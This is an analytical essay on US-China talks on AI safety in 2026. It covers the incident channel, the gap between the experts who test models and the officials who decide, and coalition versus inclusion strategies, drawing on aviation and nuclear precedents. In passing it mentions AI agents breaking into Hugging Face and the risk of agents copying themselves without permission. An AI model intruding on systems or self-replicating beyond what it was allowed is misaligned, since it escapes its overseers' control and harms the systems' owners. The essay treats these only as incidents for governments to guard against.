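Trump and Xi revived the talks during Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but the United States had issued no matching statement by the time the Asia Society wrote its analysis. In a Chinese commentary on the visit, Fudan University (2026) credited the leaders with moving AI into a "more pragmatic framework".

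Officials first discussed AI under the new arrangement on 20 September, as one subject of trade negotiations in New York. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, opposite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultations.

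Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The White House published its account of the results late on 25 September, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
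| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also claimed both countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government kept using "AI". The difference is harmless as long as both terms cover the same systems, but an American official could later argue that "super intelligence" means only the most advanced models. On that reading, an incident with an ordinary AI agent would fall outside the agreement.

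Neither text mentions testing, thresholds or limits on any model. China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two countries' militaries, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the AP that such working-level contacts could make relations stable without relying on the two leaders' friendship.

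### What the incident channel lacks

If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese bank instead, the Chinese government might have taken it for an American attack. A quick message through the channel with technical details could have prevented retaliation.

But Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel, or what each government would tell the other. By 17 November, neither government had announced who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

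Some commentators compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up. The hotline had its own equipment, and operators tested it around the clock. In 1971 the two governments also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon and a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel has no equivalent published rule on when to use it.

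A hotline between rivals also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Requiring the recipient to acknowledge every AI alert within a few hours would make a similar refusal less likely without revealing any secrets.

### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping them under human control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This went well beyond the September texts and would extend cooperation to evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluation one of the harder areas, although discussing methods is less risky than exchanging test questions.

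Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Afterwards Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military uses of AI, which would be broader than the Lima statement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as referring first to "any military decisions" and later to the launch of a "major military operation". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. The report gives only the American account and cites no agreed text.

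It is unclear whether the AI dialogue held a separate session in November. No date, list of participants or joint statement appears to be public. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may regard the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. In October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. A spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department, according to the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn.

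The known results for November are Bessent's account of a military pledge and his plans for talks on testing. The two governments have not announced a shared definition of an incident, a joint test or a working channel.

### Testers without authority

Asia Society attributes much of the difficulty to an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models are mostly not the people who can make decisions about them. Asia Society names five tasks that a government needs to combine for serious talks, and finds that each country divides them among many bodies.

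| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, the Energy Department's laboratories | Members of CnAISDA, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Judging security threats | The National Security Agency and other security agencies | The state security and public security ministries, the army |
| Weighing the effects on industry | The Commerce Department | The industry ministry, the state planning commission |
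| Negotiating abroad | The Treasury, the State Department | The foreign and commerce ministries |
| Making the final decision | The president | Xi and other party leaders |

Suppose Bessent and He want to decide how good at hacking a model must be before its home government warns the other government. Either could take a proposal to his president, but neither could explain what a score of 10 out of 16 on ExploitBench means for a power company. CAISI's staff could explain the score but could not promise that Washington would send the warning. A Chinese laboratory could run the same test but has no power over a developer such as Z.ai.

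The US Treasury has little AI experience and few staff for the work. China's foreign ministry can discuss principles, but it cannot direct the army, the security ministries or the internet regulator. Asia Society adds that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with Chinese safety researchers. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of the Chinese institutions best able to test models, is on an American trade blacklist, so inviting its experts would be awkward.

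Nuclear risk is an exception to this gap. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting. This is one reason Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction could be a good early subject for cooperation. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a third party to get such weapons. Cyberattacks are a more delicate subject, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and of copying American models by training on their answers.

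Tests for weapons knowledge, however, are among the most dangerous to share by Bucknall and colleagues' criteria. The two recommendations are compatible if the governments agree only on what developers must do. Both governments could require developers to test whether their models help with biological weapons and to block such help, while each kept its own test questions secret.

Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on the lack of technical experts. The change of president is a simpler explanation, since Trump reversed much of Biden's AI policy. But the lack of experts does help explain why the only result of 2024 was a statement that required no testing, and it could be easier to fix than mistrust. For example, the White House's plan to bring in senior CAISI officials would have testing experts work more closely with the people who can make commitments.

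### A coalition first, or China from the start

A broader dispute is over which countries should join first. Some would start with a coalition of democracies, deny China advanced chips and a role in writing the rules, and negotiate later from a stronger position. Others would include China early, because a country that is left out can build its own system. American developers are also divided, and OpenAI has supported both approaches within a few months.

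In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) proposes a detailed plan that starts with allies. Countries would regulate their largest training runs, and an international agency would check that they do. Only countries with a certified regulatory system could import the most advanced chips. The United States and its allies would also develop frontier models together in a five-phase project, with agreements with adversaries coming in the last phase.

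The plan depends on controlling chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A coalition could therefore offer something that outsiders badly want. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if developers could make frontier models without huge concentrations of chips.

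His plan is less hostile to China than a permanent ban, because a country could earn access to chips by accepting checks. A permanent ban gives China a reason to make its own chips and no reason to accept inspectors.

Events since 2024 support both sides. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American frontier despite the controls, so the coalition has less leverage than it hoped. Bessent told CNBC in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, as it tries to build its own. This is what supporters of early inclusion would predict. But he also thought China was "probably many years behind" in chips. If he is right, access to American chips should still be worth something to China.

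One weakness in the case for including China is that a forum that needed its consent might produce only statements like the one in Lima. China would also want something in return for joining, probably looser chip controls. For now it objects to being left out. When the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning criticised "closed and exclusive small circles", China News Service reported. China has also founded its own body, WAICO.

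#### Civil aviation, 1944–1970

The history of civil aviation supports starting with a coalition. In November 1944 the United States hosted a conference in Chicago to write rules for international flight. The Soviet Union was invited but withdrew shortly before the conference opened. The other countries went ahead, and their convention led to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for navigation, pilots' licences and aircraft safety. The Soviet Union joined in 1970, when its airline was already flying to many countries that used those standards.

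The coalition's rules therefore became the world's rules, but this took 26 years, and traces of the separate system lasted longer, with Russia switching its upper airspace from metres to feet only in 2011. AI is changing too fast for such a long wait. A hidden fault in a Soviet airliner also mainly endangered its passengers and the people below, whereas anyone in the world can download a dangerous open-weight model.

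#### The nuclear agency, 1953–1968

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in December 1953, but the Soviet Union at first refused to take part unless the powers also renounced nuclear weapons. The United States and seven friendly countries drafted a charter in 1955, then brought in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil. The 12 countries revised the draft in early 1956, and the agency opened in 1957 with both superpowers as members.

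Including the Soviet Union in the IAEA at first made it harder to establish strong inspections, because for several years it sided with India and others who opposed them. Its position changed in the early 1960s as it came to fear the spread of nuclear weapons. By 1968 the superpowers had jointly negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave IAEA inspectors a much larger job. They probably could not have done this if the Soviet Union had spent those years building a rival agency.

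This precedent suggests that a coalition can usefully write the first draft, provided its rival can change the text before it is final. But the comparison fails on the important question of who is inspected. The treaty required inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, so the superpowers were mostly agreeing to have others inspected. With frontier AI, the most important laboratories to inspect are in the United States and China.

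#### Separate subjects, separate timetables

Rivals can cooperate on some things and not others, though both camps tend to treat cooperation as one package. The United States can refuse to sell China its best chips, write detailed test methods with its allies, and still agree with China on what counts as a level 4 incident. Caution makes sense with chips because they are hard to take back once sold. A severity scale gives China almost nothing it could use against the United States, and it is of little use for warnings between the two countries until China accepts it.

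China's absence from the International Network is a harder case. The Network's members compare test methods in detail, and some would speak less freely with Chinese experts in the room. Instead of admitting China, the members could send it their finished guidance and invite comments before the next version. This would resemble the drafting of the IAEA's charter and would not reveal any secret tests to China.

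### When the contest blocks talks, and when it helps

Rivalry damages safety cooperation most when a proposal requires access to something valuable. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model without access to it. Asia Society warns that officials in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology. Chinese officials see American developers working closely with security agencies and may suspect that a safety test is a form of spying. Both suspicions can be reasonable even when the scientists are sincere.

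Competition to lead also blocks measures that could slow the leader down. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, but he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China gives up less by taking this position than it may seem to, since a country that is behind loses less from a rule that slows everyone.

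Competition has not stopped the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The leaders still met three days later. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think the new restrictions could strain relations in the months ahead. So far, the two governments have kept talking by avoiding any promise that would affect their developers.

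Competition can also give each government something to gain from cooperating. Bessent has complained about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use in cyberattacks. Because these models are strong and free to download, the United States would benefit if Chinese developers tested them thoroughly and gave notice before publishing the weights. China could offer to require a pause like Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3, and the United States could offer early warnings of the software flaws that its own models find, so that Chinese hospitals and banks could fix them too.

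A leader may even gain by giving safety technology away. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing how the weapons worked. A reliable way to stop AI agents from copying themselves without permission might be a modern equivalent. An American company that found one would make Americans safer by letting Chinese developers use it, as long as it did not make Chinese models more capable.

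Prestige is a less reliable incentive. Both governments want to look like the responsible leader. Bessent speaks of "the responsibilities of leadership". According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry presented the dialogue in September as part of its own constructive role in governing AI, while insisting on the central role of the UN. The desire to look responsible gives both governments a reason to announce agreements, but they get most of the credit for the announcement even if nobody staffs the channel afterwards.

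Holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks has similar advantages and drawbacks. Bessent and He have direct access to their leaders, and they can trade a concession on safety for one on tariffs. But a quarrel over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could give the incident channel its own staff and rules so that it would keep working if the trade talks failed.
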